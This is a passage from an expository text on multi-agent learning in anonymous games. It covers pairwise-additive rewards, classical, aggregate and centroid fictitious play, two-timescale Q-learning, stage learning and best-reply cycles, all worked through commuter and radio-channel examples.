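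When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Daskalakis bounds the difference between expected rewards by the *total variation distance* between the count distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here the distance is (1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 1/2. The card game for three doesn't reach this bound, but a game that needs exactly two players does, since it takes place half the time in the first case and always in the second. Because similar count distributions give similar expected rewards, some algorithms can look for approximate equilibria by searching a limited set of these distributions.

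Opponents with the same expected count can differ in how much the count varies. For n opponents who choose an action with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and an average probability of p̄, *The Poisson binomial distribution* (2019) gives the variance of the count as

n · p̄(1 − p̄) − Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̄)².

In Liu's example this is 1/2 for the coin-tossers and 0 for the other pair. For a given expected count, the count varies most when everyone has the same probability. Hoeffding proved more generally that if each additional player raises some cost by at least as much as the one before, the expected cost for a given expected count is highest when all the probabilities are equal.

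This limits how wrong Ana can be if she relies on the average when a fifth car jams the bridge and makes her drive take 60 minutes instead of 30. Suppose that on average two of the others take the bridge and two take the tunnel. If they choose independently, Hoeffding's theorem implies that Ana's expected drive over the bridge is longest when each of them tosses a fair coin. All four then take the bridge with probability 1/16, so the jam adds 30/16 minutes to the 20 she would otherwise expect, for a total of about 21.9. The tunnel takes 22 minutes, so the bridge is the right choice whatever their individual probabilities are. The averages were the same in Herdford, but the bridge took 35 minutes on average because all the drivers switched roads together, a pattern that independent strategies can't produce.

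### When the average is enough

Without the jam, Ana can calculate her expected drive time over the bridge from the average alone. It is 10 + 5 · 1.8 = 19 minutes, as before.

Her game belongs to a class known as *pairwise-additive* or *polymatrix* games, in which each reward is a sum of terms, one for each opponent. The term for opponent j depends only on the player's own action and on what j does:

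r(a, a₋ᵢ) = Σⱼ wⱼ(a, aⱼ).

Kara and Başar's example is rock-paper-scissors in which everyone plays the same move against all opponents and adds up the results. If Dev likes driving behind Ana, the game is no longer anonymous, but it is still pairwise-additive because his bonus can go into the term for Ana. The game with the jam is anonymous but not pairwise-additive, since the jam depends on what all four other players do.

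An anonymous game is pairwise-additive exactly when every player's reward is linear in the counts, meaning that it has the form

r(a, x) = Σ_b x_b · w(a, b).

One direction holds because a reward of this form is a sum of one term per opponent, where each opponent who chooses b contributes w(a, b).

For the other direction, take an anonymous game with the terms wⱼ. Trades among the opponents don't change the reward, so it equals its own average over all permutations of their actions. If x_b of the N − 1 opponents choose b, then any given opponent j ends up with b in a share x_b/(N − 1) of the permutations. The average of j's term is therefore

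Σ_b x_b/(N − 1) · wⱼ(a, b).

Adding these averages over all opponents gives the linear form, where w(a, b) is the average of wⱼ(a, b) over the N − 1 opponents.

Ana needs ten minutes to cross an empty bridge. She always has four opponents, so each opponent's term can include a quarter of this time, which makes the ten minutes a sum over opponents. Her terms, in minutes, are as follows.

| Ana's road | For each other driver on the bridge | For each in the tunnel | For each on the ring road |
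|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tunnel | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Ring road | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

With the counts (1, 2, 1), the bridge takes 7.5 + 2 · 2.5 + 2.5 = 15 minutes, as it should. Ben's terms are the same, except that each entry in the tunnel row is 2.5 higher because he dislikes the tunnel.

These nine numbers replace the 45 entries in Ana's count table. With k actions, each player in an anonymous pairwise-additive game needs k² numbers, however many players there are. For a hundred players and ten actions, that is 100 numbers each. If the game were pairwise-additive but not anonymous, a player might need 99 times as many, because the terms could differ between opponents. If it were anonymous but not pairwise-additive, a player would need a count table with about 39 trillion entries.

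The expected reward in a linear game is

R(a) = Σ_b E[x_b] · w(a, b), where E[x_b] = Σⱼ pⱼ(b).

A player therefore needs only the expected number of opponents on each action. The first equation holds even if the opponents don't choose independently, which is why the bridge took 20 minutes on average in both Evenford and Herdford when there was no jam. Kara and Başar's convergence theorem for learning from counts relies on this property.

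If rewards aren't linear, there are always some strategies for which the average gives the wrong answer. Liu's coin-tossers are enough to prove this for two actions. Let r(x) be the reward when x opponents choose the first action. Suppose that x − 1 opponents always choose the first action, two toss a coin, and the rest always choose the second. The expected count is x, and the expected reward is

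¼ · r(x − 1) + ½ · r(x) + ¼ · r(x + 1).

If the expected reward depended only on the average number of opponents choosing the first action, this would have to equal r(x), the reward when exactly x opponents always choose that action. So r(x) would have to be halfway between r(x − 1) and r(x + 1). If that holds for every x from 1 to N − 2, each additional opponent choosing the first action changes the reward by the same amount, so the reward is linear in x. With more than two actions, the same argument applies to each pair.

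Some expected rewards can be calculated from just the expected count and its variance. If x other cars make the bridge take 10 + x² minutes, the expected time is 10 plus the square of the expected count plus the variance. With the commuters' probabilities from before, the expected count is 1.8 and the variance is 0.74, so Ana's drive takes 13.98 minutes on average. Leaving out the variance would give 13.24 minutes.

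When rewards depend on a threshold, the average number of players choosing an action can be almost useless. Suppose a residents' meeting can vote only if at least 11 of Ana's 20 neighbours attend. If ten always come and ten never do, the meeting can never vote. If each of the 20 tosses a coin to decide whether to come, it can vote about 41% of the time, although the expected attendance is still ten. To find that figure, Ana has to add the probabilities of every attendance from 11 to 20.

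## Fictitious play and reward tables based on counts

In the calculations so far, Ana knew how likely each of the other commuters was to take each road. Normally she would have to guess this from their past choices. The oldest rule for this is *fictitious play*, which George Brown introduced around 1950. Each player assumes that the others will keep choosing each action as often as they have so far, and plays a best response to that assumption.

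### The classical version

In classical fictitious play, a player keeps a separate record of every opponent. Let bⱼ be the list of probabilities with which the player expects opponent j to choose each action. After round k, in which j chose some action a, the player changes this list to

bⱼ + αₖ · (eₐ − bⱼ),

where eₐ again has a 1 for action a and a 0 for every other action. The *step size* αₖ sets the weight of the latest round. If the first round is round 0 and αₖ = 1/(k + 1), all rounds count equally, and bⱼ contains the plain frequencies of j's actions. Larger steps give more weight to recent rounds. The player then works out the expected reward from each action as if the opponents chose independently with these probabilities, and takes the best action in the next round.

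Suppose the five commuters learn this way and all take the bridge on the first morning. The last two columns show how many minutes Ana expects each route to take after she sees that morning's traffic.

| Morning | Ana's road | Other drivers (bridge, tunnel, ring road) | Bridge | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bridge | (4, 0, 0) | 30 | 12 |
| 2 | tunnel | (0, 4, 0) | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | bridge | (3, 0, 1) | 21.7 | 18.7 |
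| 4 | tunnel | (1, 2, 1) | 20 | 19.5 |
| 5 | tunnel | (1, 2, 1) | 19 | 20 |
| 6 | bridge | (3, 0, 1) | 20 | 18.7 |

From the third morning on, Ben stays on the bridge and Chloe on the ring road. Dev and Eve have the same reward table as Ana and started on the same road, so they always do what she does. If the three of them have taken the bridge on a share f of mornings, then in the long run Ana expects 10 + 5 · (1 + 2f) minutes for the bridge and 12 + 5 · 2(1 − f) for the tunnel. The bridge looks faster when f is below 0.35 and the tunnel when f is above it, so f approaches 0.35. The frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium, because nobody could gain by deviating if Ana, Dev and Eve each took the bridge with probability 0.35, independently of one another.

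The drivers' actual behaviour does not converge to that equilibrium. Ana's drive would take 18.5 minutes on average in equilibrium, but she either shares the bridge with three others, which takes 25 minutes, or the tunnel with two others, which takes 22, so her average is about 23. She can see from her records how often Dev and Eve take each road, but not that they always take the same road as she does. When researchers say that fictitious play converges, they usually mean only that the frequencies converge.

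Even this doesn't happen in every game. It does happen in *potential games*, where some function of the joint action changes by exactly as much as the reward of any player who switches actions alone. The commuters' game is one, because each travel time depends only on the number of cars on that road, and Ben's and Chloe's tastes add or subtract a fixed number of minutes. Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that the frequencies converge to the set of equilibria in every potential game, and *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* shows that they end up near that set if the game is close enough to a potential game. They also converge in two-player zero-sum games, as Robinson proved in 1951, and in pairwise-additive games with more players if the rewards always add up to zero. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) attributes the first known failure, in a game with three actions for each player, to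 Shapley in 1964.

Convergence can also be very slow. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, analyses two players who use the rule in rock-paper-scissors and break ties in the same way. Both play rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on, so every round is a draw. After 900 rounds, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. Against an opponent who randomised with those frequencies, the best action would win 0.022 per round. This gain shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

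Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is at least this fast in all two-player zero-sum games. Wang disproved this with a ten-action game in which halving the gain takes about eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono then constructed games in which fictitious play is arbitrarily slow (*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, 2026). In one with 76 actions per player, halving the gain takes about 256 times as many rounds. Monderer and Shapley's theorem gives no rate for potential games, and *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) proves that convergence can take exponentially long.

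### The aggregate version

Kara and Başar replace the separate records with a single count belief. They call the result *aggregate fictitious play*. If μ̂(x) is the estimated probability of the count vector x, then a player who has just seen the counts x changes μ̂ to

μ̂ + αₖ · (eₓ − μ̂),

where eₓ has a 1 for x and a 0 for every other count vector. The player then takes the action a with the highest value of Σₓ r(a, x) · μ̂(x).

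After the six mornings above, Ana's count belief gives probability 1/6 to each of (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), 1/3 to each of (3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and zero to the other eleven count vectors. Her expected time on the bridge is (30 + 10 + 2 · 25 + 2 · 15)/6 = 20 minutes, the same as with separate records.

This is no coincidence. Both kinds of belief are weighted averages over past rounds, and since they use the same step sizes, they give each round the same weight. Let λₗ be the weight of round l, in which the counts were xₗ. The expected reward from action a under the count belief is

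Σₗ λₗ · r(a, xₗ),

which is the average reward that a would have brought in the past rounds. Now take a pairwise-additive game and let aⱼₗ be the action of opponent j in round l. With separate records, the expected reward is

Σⱼ Σₗ λₗ · wⱼ(a, aⱼₗ) = Σₗ λₗ · Σⱼ wⱼ(a, aⱼₗ) = Σₗ λₗ · r(a, xₗ).

The first step changes the order of the two sums, and the second holds because the terms for all opponents in round l add up to the reward in that round. The two versions therefore produce the same actions in every round if players start with the same actions and break ties by the same fixed rule in both.

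So in anonymous pairwise-additive games, aggregate fictitious play converges exactly when classical fictitious play does. In particular, it converges if the game is also zero-sum or a potential game. It also has the same weaknesses as classical fictitious play, so Ana, Dev and Eve still drive in convoy. Every two-player game with a common action set is both anonymous and pairwise-additive, so aggregate fictitious play also fails to converge in Shapley's game and converges just as slowly in the games of Abernethy and colleagues.

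The count belief is often longer than the separate records. A player with 20 opponents and three actions needs 60 probabilities for separate records, but 231 for a count belief. A player who knows the reward table doesn't have to store either. Ana can keep a running average, for each of the three roads, of how long it would have taken her on past mornings, so she stores only three numbers however many other drivers there are.

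This rule is older than aggregate fictitious play and doesn't require an anonymous game. In *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009) study players who respond to the frequencies of their opponents' complete joint actions. This again amounts to comparing the average reward each action would have brought. In an anonymous game, joint actions with the same counts bring the same reward, so the two rules are identical.

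### Where the two versions disagree

If rewards aren't linear in the counts, a player who keeps a separate record for each opponent may choose a different action from one who keeps a belief about the count. Suppose Ana shares a radio channel with Ben and Chloe, and each of them can try to use it or wait. Being alone on the channel earns a reward of 1, trying subtracts 0.2 whether or not it works, and waiting earns 0. So far, Ben and Chloe have taken turns while Ana waited.

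With separate records, Ana sees that Ben and Chloe each use the channel half of the time. She treats them as independent and concludes that the channel is free with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. She estimates that trying is worth 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, so she tries. With her count belief, she instead assigns probability 1 to "exactly one other user". She concludes that the channel is never free and that trying is worth −0.2, so she waits.

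The count belief is right if Ben and Chloe keep taking turns. But if Ana has seen only two rounds, with Ben on the channel in the first and Chloe in the second, each of them might instead be tossing a coin every round. In that case the channel is free a quarter of the time, and the separate records are right. Given enough rounds, the count belief would also come close to 1/4, but it would take longer because it doesn't assume that the opponents are independent.

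For anonymous games that aren't pairwise-additive, Kara and Başar call for research into whether the aggregate version can converge where the classical one doesn't. The channel game shows that the opposite can happen. If all three players start by waiting, use the same step sizes and break ties in the same way, they always act alike, because they also have the same rewards. Each player therefore only ever sees both others trying or neither.

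If the others have tried in a share f of the rounds, a player with a count belief thinks the channel is free with probability 1 − f, and tries whenever f is below 0.8. Every player's frequency of trying therefore approaches 0.8. This isn't an equilibrium, because if each player independently tried with probability 0.8, the channel would be free for any one of them only 4% of the time, and waiting would be better.

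Classical fictitious play does converge here, because this is a potential game (the potential is 0, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 when zero, one, two or three players try). From the same start, each player thinks the channel is free with probability (1 − f)², so f approaches its equilibrium value of 1 − √0.2, or about 0.55. In both versions, though, the three players collide every time they try.

Marden and colleagues avoid this with *inertia*, which means that players sometimes repeat their last action even when it is no longer a best response, for example with some fixed probability. In a potential game in which no player is ever indifferent between two actions, play then almost surely settles on a pure equilibrium. In the channel example, one player ends up using the channel and the other two wait.

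*Distributed Inertial Best-Response Dynamics* (Swenson, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) gives a short proof that play eventually settles on a pure equilibrium under a family of rules with inertia, in which beliefs put more weight on recent rounds. There is always some chance that everyone repeats their action long enough for their beliefs to catch up with it. If they aren't in equilibrium at that point, there is also some chance that exactly one player switches to a better action. A string of such events leads to a pure equilibrium, and after enough rounds there, nobody wants to leave. The probability of the whole string never falls below some positive number, so it happens eventually.

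Inertia can thus make the aggregate version converge in potential games whose rewards aren't linear, and it would also keep the commuters from all moving together. But it only works if there is a pure equilibrium to settle on, so it doesn't help in a game like rock-paper-scissors, which has none.

### Learning the rewards as well

Now suppose Ana doesn't know how long each route takes, and the times vary with the weather. In Kara and Başar's algorithm for this case, each player keeps an estimate Q(a, x) of every entry in the count table, and all the estimates start at zero. Each round goes as follows.

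1. All players act. Each sees the others' actions and their own reward R, which includes some random noise.
2. A player who took action a and saw the counts x changes that one entry to Q(a, x) + βₙ · (R − Q(a, x)), where n is the number of times the player has seen this combination. All the other entries stay the same.
3. The player updates the count belief with step size αₖ, as before.
4. With probability δ, all players *explore* in the next round, each choosing an action uniformly at random. Otherwise, each player takes the action with the highest expected reward according to their own table and count belief.

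The suggested step sizes are αₖ = (k + 1)^−0.7 for the belief and βₙ = (n + 1)^−0.6 for the table. Each sequence has an infinite sum, which lets players overcome any early error, and a finite sum of squares, which lets the noise eventually average out. The ratio αₖ/βₖ must also approach zero.

For this reason, the researchers call the algorithm *two-timescale*. The table changes faster than the beliefs, so the two can be treated separately in the proof. The beliefs hardly move while the table settles on the true average rewards, and from then on the players behave as if they had always known their average rewards. With the suggested steps, the timescales separate slowly, since (k + 1)^−0.1 is still about 0.4 after ten thousand rounds.

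The theorem assumes that the game is anonymous and pairwise-additive for every realization of the noise. The noise must be bounded, independent across rounds and players, and independent of the players' actions. The set of ε-Nash equilibria must also attract a continuous-time version of fictitious play in which players know their average rewards and explore at rate δ. Under these conditions, the frequencies of the players' actions converge to the set of ε-Nash equilibria. For zero-sum games and potential games, the attraction condition holds for every ε > 0 as long as δ is small enough.

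The result involves ε because the players never stop exploring. With three actions and δ = 0.1, each player keeps choosing every action, however bad, in at least one round in 30. The theorem doesn't establish how small δ must be for a given ε, or how long the players will need.

### The rock-paper-scissors simulation

Kara and Başar tested the algorithm on four players who each choose rock, paper or scissors and play that move against all three others. Each win adds 1 to a player's reward and each loss subtracts 1, so the reward lies between −3 and 3. They then added noise of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the reward, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each move with probability 1/3. They set δ = 0.1 and used the step sizes above.

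The first baseline was the same algorithm with separate records and a table of all joint actions. That table has 3^4 = 81 entries for each player, while the count table has 3 · C(5, 2) = 30. The second baseline was *individual Q-learning*, which Donmez and Sayin (2024) describe in *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations*. Each player keeps one estimate for each of their own actions, updates it from the rewards they receive, and chooses actions with higher estimates more often. Players don't look at each other's actions.

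The players who used counts came closer to equilibrium sooner than those in either baseline, and their curves were smoother. The errors in their tables also fell faster than those in the 81-entry tables.

The curves for the table errors are hard to compare directly because they show the total error over all entries, and the count tables have far fewer entries than the full ones. If all entries start at zero, the total error across the four players before any learning is 168 for the count tables and 360 for the full tables. The average error per entry is larger in the count tables, at 1.4 compared with 1.1.

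The distance to equilibrium doesn't have this problem. The comparison with the first baseline is more informative, since those players see exactly the same things. The individual Q-learners in the second baseline see less, and Donmez and Sayin found in simulations that observing opponents speeds up learning considerably. Some of the lead over the second baseline may therefore come from observing opponents rather than from counting.

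### How much exploration a count table saves

The theorem covers only pairwise-additive games, where an anonymous reward is linear in the counts. A player in the simulation could have estimated nine numbers instead of 30 table entries, one reward for each of its three moves against each of an opponent's three moves. These nine numbers and the average counts are enough to find a best response. Neither baseline uses this method, so the simulation shows that 30 entries are better than 81, but not that a player in such a game should use 30.

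A count table is most useful when rewards aren't linear. The theorem doesn't apply then, and as the channel game shows, players with count beliefs may end up with frequencies that are not an equilibrium even when they know the rewards. They could instead combine a count table with separate records, computing the count distribution from those records in every round. The earlier dynamic program makes this feasible if there are few actions. The shorter table would still save them just as much exploration.

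The full table has 2.7 times as many entries as the count table but takes only about 1.7 times as long to fill, because some count vectors come up less often than others when exploring players each pick an action uniformly at random. With three opponents, the counts (1, 1, 1) have probability 6/27 and (3, 0, 0) has probability 1/27. A player waits 81 exploring rounds on average to see any given one of the rarest entries in the count table, the same as for any entry in the full table. Seeing every entry at least once takes about 403 exploring rounds for the full table and 231 for the count table.

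Kara and Başar's analysis wrongly treats all ten count vectors as equally likely during exploration. Their algorithm has each player choose an action uniformly at random, which makes some count vectors more likely than others. The theorem still holds because it covers only linear rewards. Players can learn the reward table under either distribution, since they only need to keep seeing every entry. With linear rewards, beliefs matter only through the expected number of opponents choosing each action, which by symmetry is (N − 1)/k under both distributions.

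The difference matters when rewards aren't linear. In the earlier jam example, a fifth car on the bridge adds 30 minutes to Ana's drive. If all 15 count vectors were equally likely, the other four would all take the bridge one time in 15, and the jam would add two minutes to her average drive. If they each choose a road at random, this happens one time in 81, and the jam adds only 22 seconds.

In larger games, some entries come up far more often than others. With 20 opponents and three roads, the counts (7, 7, 6) come up in about 3.8% of exploring rounds, or once in 26. The counts (20, 0, 0) have probability 3^−20, or about once in 3.5 billion rounds. Replacing joint actions with counts shrinks Ana's table from ten billion entries to 693, but the entries for (20, 0, 0) take just as long to reach as before, because only one list of opponents' actions has those counts.

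Such rare cases matter because fictitious play can push similar players onto the same road, as it did with Ana, Dev and Eve. Suppose the bridge currently looks best to all 21 drivers, and Ana wants to know how long the tunnel takes when she has it to herself. Since either all players explore or none do, she finds out only in a round when everyone explores and she happens to choose the tunnel while all the others choose the bridge. With δ = 0.1, this occurs about once in 105 billion rounds. If each driver instead decided separately whether to explore, with the same probability of 0.1, it would occur about once in 120 rounds. Separate exploration therefore seems much better in a large game, and Kara and Başar expect their results to extend to it without much difficulty.

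A player who estimated nine numbers wouldn't need to wait for either event. If rewards are linear, Ana can work out the entry for an empty tunnel from ordinary mornings with some traffic on every road.

### Responding to the average player

The most compact belief is a single set of action frequencies for all players. In *Empirical Centroid Fictitious Play* (Swenson, Kar and Xavier, 2013), each player averages the action frequencies of all players, including their own, and then responds as if every opponent chose independently with those average frequencies. The average, or *centroid*, has only k numbers, however many players there are. Expected rewards are also easier to compute than with separate records because, if the average player uses a channel with probability q, the number of opponents on it has an ordinary binomial distribution.

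When Ben and Chloe take turns on the channel and Ana waits, the three rules give her three different answers. The average player uses the channel one time in three, so it looks free to her with probability (2/3)² = 4/9.

| Version | What a player records | Probabilities to store with 20 opponents and 3 actions | Value of trying the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | frequencies for each opponent | 60 | 0.05 |
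| Aggregate | frequency of each count vector | 231 | −0.20 |
| Centroid | average frequencies of all players | 3 | 0.24 |

The centroid rule is the least accurate here because it ignores both the turn-taking and the fact that Ana is the player who never uses the channel.

Swenson and colleagues prove that the centroid rule converges in potential games whose potential stays the same when any two players trade actions. The proof doesn't require linear rewards, so it covers the channel game. But the result is about the average, which converges to the equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. In the channel game, the only such equilibrium has every player try the channel about 55% of the time, which gives each an expected reward of zero. If one player always used the channel and the others always waited, that player would get 0.8 and the others would be no worse off. The centroid rule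 can't find this equilibrium because the players use different strategies in it.

The individual frequencies may not form an equilibrium. In *On Robustness Properties in Empirical Centroid Fictitious Play* (2015), Swenson, Kar and Xavier show that these frequencies approach what they call *mean-centric* equilibria, in which each player responds optimally to the average. Ana might always try, Ben about two-thirds of the time and Chloe never. The average would be the required 55%, but because Ana always tries, Ben would never find the channel free and would do better to wait. The paper also shows that the rule still works with other step sizes, including ones that give more weight to recent rounds. It works even if players make mistakes when choosing a best response, as long as these mistakes shrink to nothing over time.

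The rule is easy to use in very large groups. In one simulation, Swenson and colleagues had 400 radio users choose among ten channels, each of which had a cost that rose with its number of users. In one version, everyone knew the average frequencies. In the other, users initially knew only their own actions and exchanged estimates of the average with about nine neighbours each. Both versions approached the same equilibrium. In further runs with 50, 200 and 500 users, the speed of convergence didn't seem to depend on group size. Unlike the players in Kara and Başar's simulation, these users knew the cost of each channel from the start.

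The original commuters' game doesn't meet the condition on the potential, because its potential depends on whether Ben or Dev is in the tunnel. Swenson and colleagues handle such differences by sorting players into classes and keeping one average for each class. Ana, Dev and Eve could share a class, while Ben and Chloe would each have their own. If every player has a separate class, the rule is the same as classical fictitious play.

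## Learning from one's own rewards in a large population

The players in the last section could see everyone else's actions, but most commuters see much less. Ana knows which road she took and how long the drive was, but not how the rest of the traffic divided. She can still learn by trying each road now and then and comparing the average drive times. She needs to track only one average per road, however many other drivers there are. But the other drivers are learning too, so her averages go out of date.

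### Stage learning

Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009), in *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*, avoid this problem by having all players keep their strategies fixed for a while. They use *stage learning*, a rule Friedman and Shenker described in 1998. It divides the rounds into stages, and each player starts with a main action chosen at random.

1. In every round of a stage, the player takes the main action with probability 1 − δ. Otherwise the player explores, choosing one of the other actions at random.
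2. At the end of the stage, the player works out the average reward from each action during that stage.
3. The action with the highest average becomes the main action for the next stage.

A stage lasts 1/δ² rounds, so a player with k actions tries each action they don't normally take about 1/(δ(k − 1)) times per stage. With three roads and δ = 0.05, a stage is 400 mornings, and Ana spends about ten of them on each of the other two roads. With δ = 0.01, a stage is 10,000 mornings, and she tries each of those roads about 50 times.

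If every player found the best action exactly, players in each stage would best respond to the actions played in the stage before, a process known as *best-reply dynamics*. Kash and colleagues prove that stage learners follow this process closely under three conditions.

- There are infinitely many players, and they all have the same reward function. A player's reward depends on the player's own action and on the shares of players choosing each action.
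- Rewards are *Lipschitz*. If the shares change by a total of d, no action's expected reward changes by more than K · d, for some fixed number K.
- Best-reply dynamics converge in finitely many stages, even if players settle for actions whose reward is up to some ε > 0 below the best.

If δ is small enough, all but a small share of the players reach an approximate Nash equilibrium after a finite number of stages.

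The proof goes stage by stage. Nobody changes strategy within a stage, so in an infinite population the share of players choosing each action stays constant. Each action's rewards then vary around a fixed average, and with enough tries all but a fraction m of the players pick an action within ε/2 of the best. Together, these mistakes and the exploration change the shares by at most 2(m + δ) from what they would be if everybody followed the plan. If m + δ is below ε/(8K), no expected reward moves by more than ε/4. An action within ε/2 of the best in the real stage is therefore within ε/2 + 2 · ε/4 = ε of the best in the planned one. The errors don't build up, because players choose afresh after every stage.

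In the journal version, *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2011) use the same argument to show that learning still works if a small enough share of the players try to disrupt the others or never learn. They also extend the theorem to a finite number of player types, each with its own reward function.

### The contribution game

To see how long this takes in practice, Kash and colleagues simulated players who choose how much effort, from 0 to 19, to put into a joint project. Effort itself reduces a player's reward, but it brings a greater benefit when others also make an effort. The reward depends on the average effort of all the other players in one variant, and on the effort of one randomly chosen opponent in another. Everyone choosing 8 is an equilibrium in both. The conference and journal papers use different reward functions and settings.

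| | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for effort x when the others contribute y | 2xy − c(x), where c(x) = (x − 1)² for efforts from 2 to 8 and is higher than that above 8 | 4xy − (x − 5)³ |
| Stage length, average of all others | 250 rounds | 250 rounds |
| Stage length, random opponent | 2,000 rounds | 2,500 rounds |
| Exploration, random opponent | 1% | 5% |
| Time to converge, random opponent | about 20,000 rounds | about 10,000 rounds |

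In both papers, two players behaved chaotically. Ten players learned but often made mistakes, and a hundred settled quickly near 8. Populations of up to 5,000 gave similar results. Learning took roughly ten times as long with random opponents as with the average, mostly because the stages had to be longer, while the number of stages was about the same.

Because the reward is linear in y, the two variants have the same expected rewards and differ only in noise. Suppose a hundred players with the 2011 rewards all aim for 8 and explore 5% of the time. Effort 9 then earns 4.7 less than effort 8 on average. Against a random opponent, the reward from a single try at 9 has a standard deviation of about 49, because the opponent occasionally explores. A stage of 2,500 rounds includes only six or seven tries, and their average still has a standard deviation of about 19. If the reward depends on the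 average of the 99 others, the standard deviation of a single try is only 4.9, so one try is as informative as 99 tries against random opponents.

Kash and colleagues conclude that the designer of a large system could speed up learning by publishing statistics about what players do. A player who knows how rewards depend on the average effort could then calculate the expected reward without waiting for enough matches. A daily traffic count would help Ana in the same way.

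Each mistake also matters less when there are more players. With the 2011 rewards, if one of two players mistakenly drops their contribution from 8 to 4, the other's best reply is to contribute nothing. Among a hundred players, the same mistake lowers the average that the others face by only 0.04, and their best reply is still 8.

The players reached 8 partly because of where they started. Contributing nothing is the best reply whenever the others average less than 4.75, so it is also an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing. (This is also true of the 2009 rewards when nobody explores.) Random starting choices average 9.5. The best reply to that is 9, and the best reply to 9 is 8. If everyone had started at zero, they would have stayed there, because exploring 5% of the time raises the average effort only to 0.5. Each player earns about 125 when everyone chooses zero, compared with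 229 when everyone chooses 8.

Kash and colleagues also show that learning can be slow when the theorem's conditions don't hold. In a game for three players, the best reply to everyone choosing x is x + 1, up to a top action of 39, and one mistake can send all three back to the lowest action. Without mistakes they would reach the top action in at most 42 stages, but stage learners took about 247 on average. A large population has the same problem if everyone's reward depends on three particular people, but such a game is not anonymous.

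The Lipschitz condition also matters. In another game, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 10 if all the other players choose the same action, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise. If players started evenly split and always made exact best replies, they would all switch to the safe action and then to the risky one, where each would receive 10. But stage learners keep exploring, so in a large population the other players almost never all choose the same action. Nearly everyone stays with the safe action and receives 1.

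### Two equally good roads

Best-reply dynamics don't always converge in anonymous games with smooth rewards. They can fail in road traffic, for example. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a north road and a south road. Each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, so if the drivers split evenly, everyone needs 20 minutes.

Now suppose 510 drivers start on the north road and 490 on the south road. The north road takes 20.2 minutes and the south road 19.8. If the stage is long enough for everyone to notice the difference, they all make the south road their main road. With δ = 0.05, about 950 of them then take 29 minutes, while the 50 exploring the north road take 11. In the next stage everyone switches to the north road, and in the stage after that they all switch back. Each road gets half the traffic in the long run, but the average drive takes 28 minutes instead of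 20.

The theorem can't be used here, probably because it assumes that all the players have the same reward function. If one action is best, it is then best for everyone, and they all choose it. The dynamics can therefore settle only where everyone wants to choose the same action, as in the contribution game. With several types of player, everyone of the same type has to choose the same action.

Two players can get into a similar cycle. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies potential games in which the potential at each joint action is random. If both players simultaneously play a best response to each other's last action, and there are enough actions, they almost always end up alternating between two joint actions. With probability at least 95%, they reach this cycle within about ten steps.

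When two players best-respond simultaneously, they can keep miscoordinating, like two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping aside in the same direction. Player 1's action today depends only on player 2's action yesterday, which depends only on player 1's action the day before. The simultaneous process therefore consists of two separate chains of alternating best responses. Each chain leads to an equilibrium, but usually not to the same one, so on any given day the two players are usually playing their parts in different equilibria.

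With three or more players the chains no longer separate, and in simulations the probability that the players reached an equilibrium approached one as the number of actions grew. But this result is about typical games with random potentials. In the game with two roads, which is also a potential game, a thousand drivers still switch back and forth between the roads.

### Moving a few players at a time

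The drivers overshoot because they all move at once. Let x be the list of shares on each road, BR(x) the shares if everyone chose a best response to x, and α the share of players who revise their choice at the same time. The new shares are then

x + α · (BR(x) − x).

With α = 1, everyone revises and the traffic swings from one road to the other. A smaller α describes players with inertia, like those in the last section.

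Suppose all 1,000 drivers start on the north road and a tenth of them reconsider their choice each day. The number on the north road then falls to 900, 810, 729, 656, 590 and 531. It then slightly overshoots the middle and keeps crossing it, but the swings involve about 50 drivers instead of all of them. If drivers also ignore gains of less than two minutes, traffic stops changing at 531, where switching roads would save a driver only 1.2 minutes. Kash and colleagues suggest both remedies, random updating and a tolerance, for games in which best replies oscillate.

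A learning rule that takes small steps trades speed for precision. For large games in which no player has much influence, *Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence* (2013) gives a bound on the time to equilibrium that is proportional to 1/α, where α is the step size. Its bound on how far the players end up from an exact equilibrium includes a term proportional to α.

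The smallest step is for one player to revise at a time. From a split of 510 and 490, ten drivers move to the south road one after another, and then nobody wants to move. In potential games, the order in which players revise does not affect whether they reach an equilibrium, but in other games it can matter a great deal. Heinrich, Jang, Mungo and colleagues (2023), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, find that players who take turns in a fixed order reach a pure equilibrium in only a vanishingly small fraction of large games, while players who take turns in a random order do so in almost all large games that have one. This fits Milchtaich's example of a cycle that a random order breaks.

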